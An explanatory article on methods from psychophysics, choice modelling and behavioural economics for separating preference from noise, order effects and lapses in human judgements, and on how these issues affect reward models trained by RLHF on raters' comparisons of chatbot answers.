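# Inferring a noisy person's preferences: methods from experimental psychology and economics, and their use by AI systems

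## How one answer mixes preference, noise and framing

Preference measurement means inferring from a person's answers which of several options better serves that person's own aims, and by how much. Psychologists and economists have developed methods for this over more than a century. Developers of AI systems now depend on it too, because they train chat assistants partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. But people often answer the same question differently the second time, and changing the wording or the order of the options can change their answer. Measuring a preference therefore requires separating it from random variation and from the effects of how the question was presented.

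A rater is a person whose judgements a company uses to train or evaluate an AI system. Suppose a rater asks the system why her bread will not rise, and it shows her two answers. Answer T is thorough and covers yeast, temperature, kneading and proving time. Answer S names the most likely cause in two sentences. She has to pick one, with no button for "equal" or "don't know". This is called a forced choice, and she picks T.

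T may serve her better. But she may have been wavering, and might pick S tomorrow. T may have benefited from appearing first on the screen. Or she may have clicked without reading either answer.

### The choice equation

One equation gives each of these possibilities its own term:

P(choose T) = L/2 + (1 − L) F((D + b f)/s)

D is the utility difference, or how much better T is than S for this rater, and is negative if S is better. The noise scale s is the size of the random part of her judgement, which produces response noise, meaning variation in her answers to the same question under the same conditions. A frame is a feature of the question's presentation, such as order or wording, that changes answers but that the analyst assumes does not change the preference. Here the frame is the order, so f is +1 when T comes first and −1 when S does, and b is the strength of the order's effect. F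 is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into one half and large positive numbers into probabilities close to 1. The lapse rate L is the share of occasions on which she answers without regard to the options, through inattention or a slip. She picks T by chance on half of those occasions, which gives the L/2 term.

Suppose D = 1, s = 1, b = 0.5 and L = 0.1. With T first, F(1.5) is 0.818, and the probability of choosing T is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.818, or about 79%. With S first, F(0.5) is 0.622 and the probability drops to about 61%, although her preference is the same. Without the push and the lapses, she would pick T 73% of the time in either order.

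With these numbers, a single choice is also only weak evidence about D. Suppose the company initially thought D was equally likely to be −1 or +1. After she picks T once, +1 is about twice as likely as −1 if T came first, and nearly three times as likely if T came second, because she chose it despite the order effect. The probability of choosing T depends only on the ratios D/s and b/s, so choices alone cannot determine the size of D in absolute units.

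Noise of this kind is easy to find among people who judge AI output. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who picked her favourite with probability 0.8 on each occasion would agree with herself equally often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, although the comparison is rough because the scale also allowed "about the same". Agreement was 74% where participants had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The equation predicts this difference, because noise reverses a choice more often when D is smaller relative to s. The researchers also excluded 151 of their 972 main judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.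 Some of the excluded judgements were presumably lapses.

A natural experiment on the effect of order began in August 2009, when the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange stopped listing equally scored answers oldest first and started shuffling them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compares the two periods. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random. The effect of being listed first grew with the number of answers on the page, so it would probably be smaller for a pair like T and S.

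### Where the equation comes from

The split between b and s is the oldest part and comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. Ernst Weber had already measured how far two stimuli must differ before people notice. Gustav Fechner had the more ambitious goal of finding a unit and a scale for the intensity of sensation itself, as *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* explains. In one of his procedures, a listener adjusts a sound until it seems equal to a fixed standard, and does this many times. The matches scatter around a centre, which may itself differ from the standard. In the modern definitions in *Onset-Duration Matching of Acoustic Stimuli Revisited*, the constant error is the signed distance from the standard to the centre, and the width of the scatter measures precision. Earlier psychologists called the scatter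 the variable error. A constant error that arises because the standard always comes first is the precursor of b, and the variable error is the precursor of s.

Fechner knew the true weight of each object, so he could measure the constant error by comparing people's judgments with it. An experimenter can't do this in the bread example, because no instrument gives the true value of answer T.

Louis Thurstone found a way to do without the instrument. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that an observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. Each option, on this account, produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. How often T beats S then reveals how far apart the typical values are:

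u_T − u_S = x √(σ_T² + σ_S² − 2 r σ_T σ_S)

The u's are the typical values, the σ's are the spreads of the two impressions, r is the correlation between their fluctuations, and x is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of T picks. In Thurstone's simplest case, the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, which leaves u_T − u_S = 1.414xσ. If the rater picks T on 76% of occasions, x is about 0.71, so T's typical value is about one spread above S's. The calculation uses no physical units such as grams or decibels, so the method can also be applied to handwriting, opinions or chatbot answers. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called this independence from physical measurement perhaps the law's principal characteristic.

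Ernst Zermelo used the logistic form in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In the Bradley-Terry model, each option has a positive strength π, and T wins with probability π_T/(π_T + π_S). Writing π as e^(u/s) turns this into F(D/s). In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Under this axiom, adding a medium-length answer alongside T and S would reduce picks of both by the same proportion. Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them matters little.

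In a random utility model, a person picks the option whose utility plus a random term is highest. The rater picks T over S when u_T + ε_T exceeds u_S + ε_S. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that if the random terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, their difference follows the logistic curve used in Bradley-Terry.

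Daniel McFadden built choice modelling on this idea to forecast demand. By his own account in Access Magazine, he set out in the early 1970s to predict how many commuters would use BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. His survey-based model predicted 6.3% of work trips, against an official forecast of about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, having overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station. An accurate total therefore does not show that a model has estimated each preference correctly. The randomness in McFadden's model came from differences in taste across a population, whereas Thurstone's basic case concerned one observer who wavers.

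Experimental economists wanted to measure the utility of money and to test theories of choice under risk. Even when they stated every payoff and probability in the laboratory, people's choices were still random. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee used this randomness in 1951 to measure preferences: if a person chose each of two gambles half the time, they inferred that she valued the two equally. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, points out that this inference assumes the person values each option accurately and that noise enters only when she compares the values. The choice equation makes the same assumption.

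Noise may affect a person's apparent preferences as well as the randomness of their choices. Woodford describes work by Khaw and colleagues in which people choose between a sure sum and a gamble, and noise blurs their sense of the amounts before they value either option. Someone who makes the best use of these blurred impressions will turn down some gambles that pay more on average, and so will look averse to risk while trying only to maximise money. In the experiments, the subjects whose choices were more random also looked more risk-averse, as this account predicts. An analyst who fitted the choice equation to their answers would mistake part of the noise for preference. Something similar could happen with the rater who skims T. If she assumes that the parts she missed are typical of such answers, her carelessness changes D as well as s.

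### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train AI models. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on example answers. They have it produce two or more answers to the same question and ask raters which are better. They use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts how highly raters would score the answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

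The reward model learns by the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each pair scores r_T and r_S, and if the rater chose T, training reduces the loss −log F(r_T − r_S). When r_T exceeds r_S by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks T and 1.31 if she picks S. If raters pick T 73% of the time, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

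This fit keeps only D/s from the choice equation. It fixes L and b at 0 and measures scores in units of s. With the numbers above, where the true D/s is 1, fitting many of the rater's answers would give the following results.

| Order on the screen | Share choosing T | Gap that the Bradley-Terry fit returns |
|---|---|---|
| T always first | 79% | 1.30 |
| T always second | 61% | 0.45 |
| Each order half the time | 70% | 0.84 |

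Showing each order equally often removes most of the error, but the estimate still falls short of 1. Averaging over the two orders alone would give 0.94, and lapses account for the rest of the shortfall. The fit ranks T above S in all three rows, but only because D is large. If D were 0.3 and T were always shown second, the fit would rank S above T.

Some developers have put the missing terms back. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game players on people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors however obvious the better clip is. This is the choice equation with L = 0.1 and no frame. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) add an order term for language models acting as judges, but their equation for human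 judgements has none. The term has the same form as b f, which statisticians had worked out by 1977.

It is hard to tell from ordinary training data whether the order of two responses affects which one human raters prefer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that their annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, which would be a framing effect, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which would be a real difference in quality. Annotators had also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the second came out ahead by a similar margin. This fits a difference in quality but does not rule out an effect of order on the scores too.

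The same dataset shows how far RLHF is from the conditions Thurstone had in mind. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* says that his law ideally applies when a single observer judges each pair several hundred times. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair. Thurstone did allow a group to stand in for one observer, provided it "is not split in some curious way with prejudices", but raters may well be split. If 73% of them choose T, every rater may lean mildly towards it, or 73% may always want thorough answers and the rest always short ones. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases. Wang and colleagues also dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and a further 22% of samples whose average preference was near zero, which makes the training labels cleaner but also makes the raters look less noisy than they were.

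Even the fuller equation misses one distortion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may choose a longer answer because it appears more helpful. Length is a property of T itself, not of how the question is put, so changing the order will not expose the distortion. The fit will count the effect of length as part of D, even if the short answer would have got the bread to rise sooner.

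### Three ways an AI system questions people

How much of this a developer can correct depends on who writes the questions and how many answers each person gives. In bulk collection, the developer sets the format in advance and many people fill it in. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract with a data vendor, with detailed instructions, weekly batches over about six weeks, and a price of around $500,000 for a small order. Chat products also show ordinary users two answers and record which one they pick. Randomising the order of the answers costs almost nothing in bulk collection, but getting repeated answers from the same person costs money because each repeat takes the place of a new comparison.

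A system can also choose which comparisons to ask people to make. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, each on a different resampling of the answers so far, and used each model to predict the winner of many candidate pairs. They then sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They call the method crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Selecting pairs this way also means that the rater no longer sees typical pairs, and that her earlier choices, including the noise in them, affect which pairs she sees next.

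An assistant that questions its user in conversation has the least information to work with. It might ask the baker, "Do you want the full explanation or just the quick fix?" She answers once, so the assistant can't tell from her answer whether her preference is settled or passing, and any estimate of s or L has to come from other people or other questions. The assistant also makes up the wording on the spot. "Just" makes the quick fix sound slight. The next user will get a different sentence, so f no longer has two known values that a designer could balance.

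## What choices can and cannot reveal about preferences

More answers would help an assistant that questions its user only once, but some quantities would stay unknown however many answers the user gave. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, under stated assumptions. The choice equation has a mild identification problem, because choices determine only the ratio D/s. A more serious problem is that choices may not determine the sign of D, which indicates whether the rater prefers T or S.

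### Every reward fits some planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an AI system that already knows what a person would do in every situation and only has to work out what she is trying to achieve. They model her behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how well each action in each situation serves her aims. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R fit the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

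For any reward, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. The rater could value thorough answers, short answers or something unrelated to the answers, and each of these aims, with a suitable planner, would lead to exactly the choices she makes. Watching her for longer can't help, since the system already knows all her behaviour. Asking her can't help either, because what she says is also behaviour, and the system could use it only by assuming that she reports her aims correctly.

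When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Running the planner on the reward gives the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour, because they need only a few lines of code on top of a description of it. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it, so the rater wants nothing and acts from habit. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

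A believable account of her would probably be longer, because it would have to include the size of each of her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the believable account is longer, and give qualitative arguments for this. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true account was the shortest.

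Their most troubling pair, which does not depend on the conjecture, reverses both the true planner and the true reward. The reversed reward gives the person exactly the opposite aims, and the reversed planner works against whatever aims it is given. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour is the same, and the program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

The choice equation has a reversed pair of its own. Its planner is the rule that turns D into a probability, and changing the signs of D, b and s together leaves (D + b f)/s as it was. With 10% lapses, as before, the two readings of the rater give these results:

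| Reading | D | b | s | Picks T when T is first | Picks T when T is second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She tends to pick the better answer | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 79% | 61% |
| She tends to pick the worse answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 79% | 61% |

No number of further choices between T and S could separate the two rows. Taking s to be positive is a substantive assumption that people tend to pick what serves them. Every Bradley-Terry reward model builds in this assumption, because its scores are measured in positive units of s. If the assumption were false, training a language model to score well would steer the model towards the answers that serve people worst.

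The same choice can also fit opposite rewards when the planner is perfectly sensible. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold with a very strong hand. She calls. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that he has an even better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to distinguish these motives, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

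Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. These normative assumptions concern which aims are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Some are better than others because much less has to be true for them to hold. Suppose a developer assumes only that the rater would rather have an answer about bread than a page of random letters. If she picks the answer about bread, s is positive for that question, and if s has the same sign for every question, her choice rules out the second row of the table. The developer could still be wrong about a rater who chooses well in most cases but reliably prefers answers that are confident and wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

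### When the more popular option is worse on average

Suppose the developer also assumes the random utility model, in which the rater picks whichever answer is better for her at that moment. This rules out the reversed reading, but her choice probabilities still do not reveal which answer has the higher utility on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) set out this result in *Time Will Tell* and describe it as well known among specialists but rarely stated. The share of occasions on which she picks T shows how often the momentary difference in utility is above zero. D is the average of those differences, and it can be negative even when most of them are positive.

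Suppose that on 70% of occasions the rater has time to read, and T is better for her by 1. On the other 30% she has dough on her hands, and T is worse by 3. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so S is better for her on average, although she picks T 70% of the time. In the model, D is −0.2 and the random part, which must average zero, is +1.2 on 70% of occasions and −2.8 on the rest. A Bradley-Terry fit would estimate D/s as ln(0.7/0.3), or about +0.85. More answers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its sign.

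Skewed noise of this kind can arise naturally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her tolerance for risk changes from one occasion to the next, and is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, yet the gamble has the higher average utility, because when she is more tolerant of risk she values it far more than the sure payment.

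If the noise is symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to add any given amount as to subtract it, then picking T more than half the time does mean that D is positive. Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve are both symmetric, so their fitting about equally well is no evidence for symmetry. Assumptions about noise can also affect which theory of choice does best. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a dataset of risky choices in which expected utility theory did worse than its rivals when the analysts assumed that noise was equally large in every choice. When the analysts let its size vary, the rivals no longer did better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times, which under some conditions reveal the sign of D without assuming symmetry.

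### Preferences that people make up while answering

So far we have assumed that the rater has a definite value of D for an analyst to find. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews evidence that people often have no such value. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind.

In one of the best-known experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered gamblers on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but when asked for the minimum price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher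 about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot. Ordinary response noise would produce reversals in both directions, but these were overwhelmingly cases of choosing the safer bet and pricing the long shot higher.

Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments around thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, including the fact that psychologists had run it, and still found reversals. Later work traced most reversals to people overpricing the bet that offered a larger prize at longer odds. Slovic and his colleagues explain this by noting that a price is in dollars, so it draws attention to the dollars at stake. When the prizes were not money but things like cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.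 If choosing and pricing give opposite rankings, an analyst needs some reason to call one of them the preference.

Preference reversals did finally disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have helped people discover a ranking they already had, but the result doesn't show this, because people facing those penalties would have learned to be consistent whichever ranking they settled on. A better argument for stable preferences is that the casino bets were close in value. People may construct a preference between two nearly equal gambles and still have a settled one between a correct answer about bread and a wrong one. Slovic similarly limits the claim that people construct their preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

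Slovic's practical advice comes from an earlier critique of surveys that put a money value on the environment. On this view, survey designers should work like architects, helping people build a defensible judgement, rather than like archaeologists uncovering one. This poses a difficulty for AI training, because whoever helps people build a judgement has some influence over it.

### Relying on agreement or on a model of mistakes

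Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid relying on hidden preferences by defining a person's welfare by her choices alone. Under their definition, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. If the frame changes her choice, they leave the two options unranked. They prove that these rankings never form a cycle. Their criterion also never overrules a choice that the analyst has accepted as a guide to her welfare, and no other criterion with that property ranks more pairs.

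This approach is attractive because it assumes little about the mind. Bernheim defends it elsewhere by arguing that it needs no potentially unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. It still needs normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The analyst has to decide what counts as a frame and which choices to discard, for instance because the person was confused or someone was manipulating her.

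The criterion also works poorly when choices are noisy. The rater in the table picks S 21% of the time when T comes first and 39% when S comes first. Because she sometimes picks each answer in each order, the criterion doesn't rank them. An analyst could count only her more frequent choice in each order, but treating that choice as the better one again assumes that the noise is symmetric.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the criterion typically ranks few pairs, and fewer as data accumulate, because a new frame can break an agreement but never create one. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested two approaches of this type on standard laboratory and field data and found that they usually left little ambiguity about what a person should choose. This weakens the objection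 for ordinary choices, but is weaker evidence about subtle comparisons between chatbot answers.

Rubinstein and Salant's own method is to state how a person's mistakes arise, then work backwards to the preferences that could have produced her answers. In one of their examples, someone ranks three political parties as Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. If her errors can swap neighbours in her true ranking but never put her last choice above her first, then her true first and last choices must appear in the same order both times. The only pair that does is Centre above Right, so her true ranking must be Centre, Left, Right, although she never gave it.

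This method can draw conclusions from conflicting answers, and some sets of answers would refute the assumed model. It can even conclude the opposite of what a person answered every time. In another of their examples, a person ranks four options as c, b, a, d and later as d, b, a, c. She puts b above a both times, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would favour b over a. Now suppose that whenever she reverses two options, she also reverses everything between them in her true ranking. Then only the true rankings c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c could produce both answers, and each puts a above b.

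The example also shows the method's weakness, which is that the conclusion depends entirely on the assumed mistakes. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, note that competing models can be hard to tell apart from behaviour and yet imply different preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a model of mistakes is a planner, and the analyst has to choose it. Relying on agreement also fails when someone makes the same mistake in every frame, as Goldin and Reck say of their own assumption about consistent choosers. Their method, which estimates preferences from the people whom a frame does not sway, would count a rater who overvalues length as preferring T.

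### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside a shell of faulty psychology. They argue that much of this work assumes such an agent, and that economists correct people's choices for bias to recover what it wanted. They see no psychological evidence that it exists.

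In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it. Students who had no mug and simply chose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but rationality alone doesn't determine which figure is wrong.

"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" bases its main argument on an ordinary man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. The paper compares him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Removing Joe's errors would then leave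 his choice just as dependent on the order of the food.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the best case for the opposing view. He treats a preference as a judgement about which option is better, based on everything the person considers relevant. A cake's position on a counter is no reason to value it more highly, so on his view a preference that depended on position would be a mistake. Infante and colleagues answer that Hausman does not claim that reasoning always produces a ranking. If rationality required SuperReasoner to have one anyway, he might have to invent it, and an invented ranking would not reveal what Joe wants.

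This argument applies only where reasons don't settle the choice, and often they do. Infante and colleagues accept that when energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who pays more than she needs to has made a mistake. Choosing between two answers that blame a user's flat loaf on different causes is like choosing a tariff, because following the advice will either make the dough rise or not. Choosing between a friendly tone and a brisk one is more like choosing between cake and fruit. A single set of "helpfulness" ratings mixes both kinds of choice, so a developer can reasonably correct for bias in some comparisons but has no standard to correct towards in others.

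### What to write down before collecting data

A developer can measure preferences without settling this dispute, but has to choose assumptions, and it is better to record them before collecting answers. The developer must first decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would still matter if someone else chose for the person. The order of T and S on the screen would not matter to a rater who simply received one of them, so order is a frame. The length of T would matter because she would still have to read it, so length is part of the answer. For an assistant that words its own questions, the developer can adopt a rule, such as counting all wordings that offer the same two answers as one question.

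The developer also has to decide what counts as noise. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. Her choices don't conflict, because what she wants changes with the season. Similarly, what the rater with dough on her hands wants depends on whether she is in a hurry. If the system records this, the average of −0.2 separates into two clear preferences, for T when she has time and for S when she doesn't. The remaining variation is noise, and the developer should state whether the analysis assumes it is symmetric.

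The last decision is what result would show that there is no preference to find. The fit alone can't show this, because it gives a value of D for any set of answers, even those of a rater who has no view and clicks anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report signs of unstable ratings in two datasets of human feedback. They accept that someone who picks one reply in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, but they want developers to separate such preferences from non-attitudes and from answers that depend on wording or order.

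Suppose the rater picks T 80% of the time when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. With no lapses, the equation gives D = 0. She may have read both answers and found them equally good, or she may have no view and mostly click on whichever comes first. The developer could correct a mistake in T that matters for her bread, and ask again. If she had found the answers equally good and notices the correction, she should now pick T more often in both orders. If her choices don't change, the developer should record that it found no preference on this question and leave her answers out of the reward model's training data.

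## Choosing the form of the question and the reward for answering

A rater who finds T and S equally good cannot report this in a forced choice. Other forms of question would let her, but each introduces its own errors. The table compares six forms, using the two answers about bread as an example.

| Form | What the rater does | Error it removes | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Says whether T is good enough | S, and its place on the screen, no longer affect her view of T | Her bar for "good enough" affects every answer |
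| Rating | Scores T from 1 to 7 | A single yes or no hides how good T is | Raters use the scale differently, and one rater may use it differently from day to day |
| Forced choice | Picks T or S | Her bar applies to both answers and cancels out | Guesses between equal answers look like preferences |
| Choice with a tie option | Picks T, S or "equal" | She no longer has to guess | Raters need differences of different sizes before they pick a side |
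| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and worst of several answers | Differences in the use of a scale disappear, and fewer questions cover more pairs | One slip distorts several pairs at once |
| Stated price | Names a sum of money for T | Utility differences get a common unit | The question draws attention to money and may invite bargaining |

### Sensitivity and the bar for saying yes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates a person's bar for saying yes from her ability to tell things apart. It assumes that each item produces a noisy impression and that the person says yes when the impression exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impressions of two kinds of item, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The measure c gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint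 between those averages.

Suppose a company plants factual mistakes in half of a batch of answers and asks a rater whether each answer contains one. She flags 80% of the faulty answers, which is her hit rate H, and 30% of the sound ones, which is her false-alarm rate FA. The two measures are

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d' is 1.37 and c is −0.16. The negative c means that she leans towards saying yes. A second rater flags 60% of the faulty answers and 13% of the sound ones. Her d' is 1.38 and her c is 0.44. She catches fewer mistakes, but she tells faulty answers from sound ones equally well and simply wants more evidence before she flags anything. A developer who looked only at hit rates would wrongly conclude that the first rater had the sharper eye.

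With preferences there are no planted mistakes to check against. If the question is "Would this answer help you?", the probability of a yes is F((u − k)/s), where u is the answer's utility and k is the rater's criterion. Raising u and k by the same amount changes nothing, so we can't tell from one answer's yes rate whether the answer is good or the rater is lenient. The yes rates for two answers can still give D if k stays the same. A rater who says yes to T 73% of the time and to S 50% of the time puts T ahead by one unit of noise. But if she judged T in the morning and had grown stricter by the time she reached S, part of that gap would come from the change in k.

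Instructions such as "be strict" only partly control k. *Who Gives a Criterion Shift* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020) reports that people who know one kind of error is worse than the other still shift their criterion too little on average. People also differ widely, with some shifting it well and others not at all. A seven-point rating scale makes the problem worse because each rater has to place six such boundaries.

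If the rater compares T and S directly, she applies the same standard to both answers, which avoids the problem. But she still needs a policy for the pairs she is unsure about.

### Moving the curve without losing precision

An experiment on eyesight shows how much that policy can distort a measurement. In *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity* (Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues, 2011), observers saw a row of three blurred dots for a fifth of a second and had to say whether the middle dot was above or below the line through the outer two. The psychometric function here is the curve relating the middle dot's displacement to the probability of answering "up". Its midpoint is the displacement at which the observer answers "up" half the time, and its spread measures the noise.

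In some sessions, observers tried to be accurate. In others, they had to answer correctly when the displacement was clear but always press the same one of the two buttons when they were unsure. For one observer, the midpoint moved from −0.57 to 1.00, in hundredths of the distance between dots, while the spread went from 2.11 to 2.29, a change small enough to be chance. The other two also moved their midpoints without a reliable change in spread. Two of the three observers did the same when judging whether the middle dot was left or right of centre.

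In a second experiment, Morgan and colleagues gave feedback that marked answers right or wrong against an arbitrary, displaced standard. Observers moved their curves to the new standard in all five comparisons, and their precision clearly suffered in only one. Two of the three observers were also co-authors, so the experiment would be weak evidence of how often people do this, but it supports the study's claim that they can.

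The spread does not change because an observer who answers "up" whenever she is unsure still uses a single boundary, like any other observer, but puts it in a different place. She answers "down" only when her impression falls below some negative level, and "up" otherwise, even when she has a weak downward impression.

The same thing can happen with the bread answers. Suppose T and S are equally good for the rater, and she feels unsure whenever her impressions of them differ by less than half a unit of noise. She has been told that thoroughness is good, so she picks T when unsure. She then picks T unless S seems better by more than half a unit, which means she picks T F(0.5), or 62%, of the time. A rater who truly prefers T by half a unit would also pick it 62% of the time. Testing other pairs of thorough and short answers would not tell the two raters apart, because their curves are identical.

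A change in perception can change c without changing d', so researchers can't assume that a change in c alone comes from a change in policy, as they sometimes do. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers who classified lines of 5 and 7 cm as short or long. Arrow tails at the ends made the lines look shorter or longer, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The illusion changed c but not d', even though the simulated criterion stayed at 6 cm and only the lines' apparent length changed.

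A shifted curve therefore does not show whether the person's perception changed or her policy for answering did. Likewise, a positive b in the choice equation could mean that the first answer on the screen looks better to the rater, or that she picks the first answer when she can't decide. More data can sometimes separate the two. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* describes people who judged faces after adapting to happy or sad ones. In a model of how evidence builds up to a decision, most of the shift in their curves came from perception and a smaller part from their decision rule. A simpler approach is to give people a button for the cases they can't decide.

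### The case for a tie button

Fechner reached this view early. He first made people say which of two weights was heavier, but later discarded all the experiments he had run that way and let people answer that they were undecided. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, who tell this story in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (2019), argue that modern researchers were wrong to return to forced answers. Researchers tell observers to guess when undecided, then analyse the answers with a model in which observers are never undecided.

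In their own model, the observer can judge "first", "second" or "equal", whatever buttons she has. She judges two things equal when the difference between her impressions of them falls between two boundaries. If there is no "equal" button, she has to turn that judgement into one of the other answers, and how she does so distorts the data.

Suppose D = 1 and s = 1, the rater never lapses, and the order of the answers doesn't affect how good they look to her. She judges T and S equal when her impressions of them differ by less than δ = 1. She then finds T better F(D − δ) = 50% of the time, S better F(−D − δ) = 12% of the time, and the two equal the remaining 38% of the time. A forced choice gives the following results.

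| What she does when the answers seem equal | Picks T when T is first | Picks T when T is second | Gap that a Bradley-Terry fit to both orders returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the first answer | 88% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Guesses evenly | 69% | 69% | 0.80 |
| Picks the second answer | 50% | 88% | 0.80 |

The true gap is 1. Anyone who saw the 88% and the 50% would report a strong order effect, although the order never changed how good either answer seemed to her. Guessing evenly between the two answers when undecided hides the order effect but still shrinks the estimated gap. Fechner's remedy of counting each undecided answer as half right and half wrong has the same effect.

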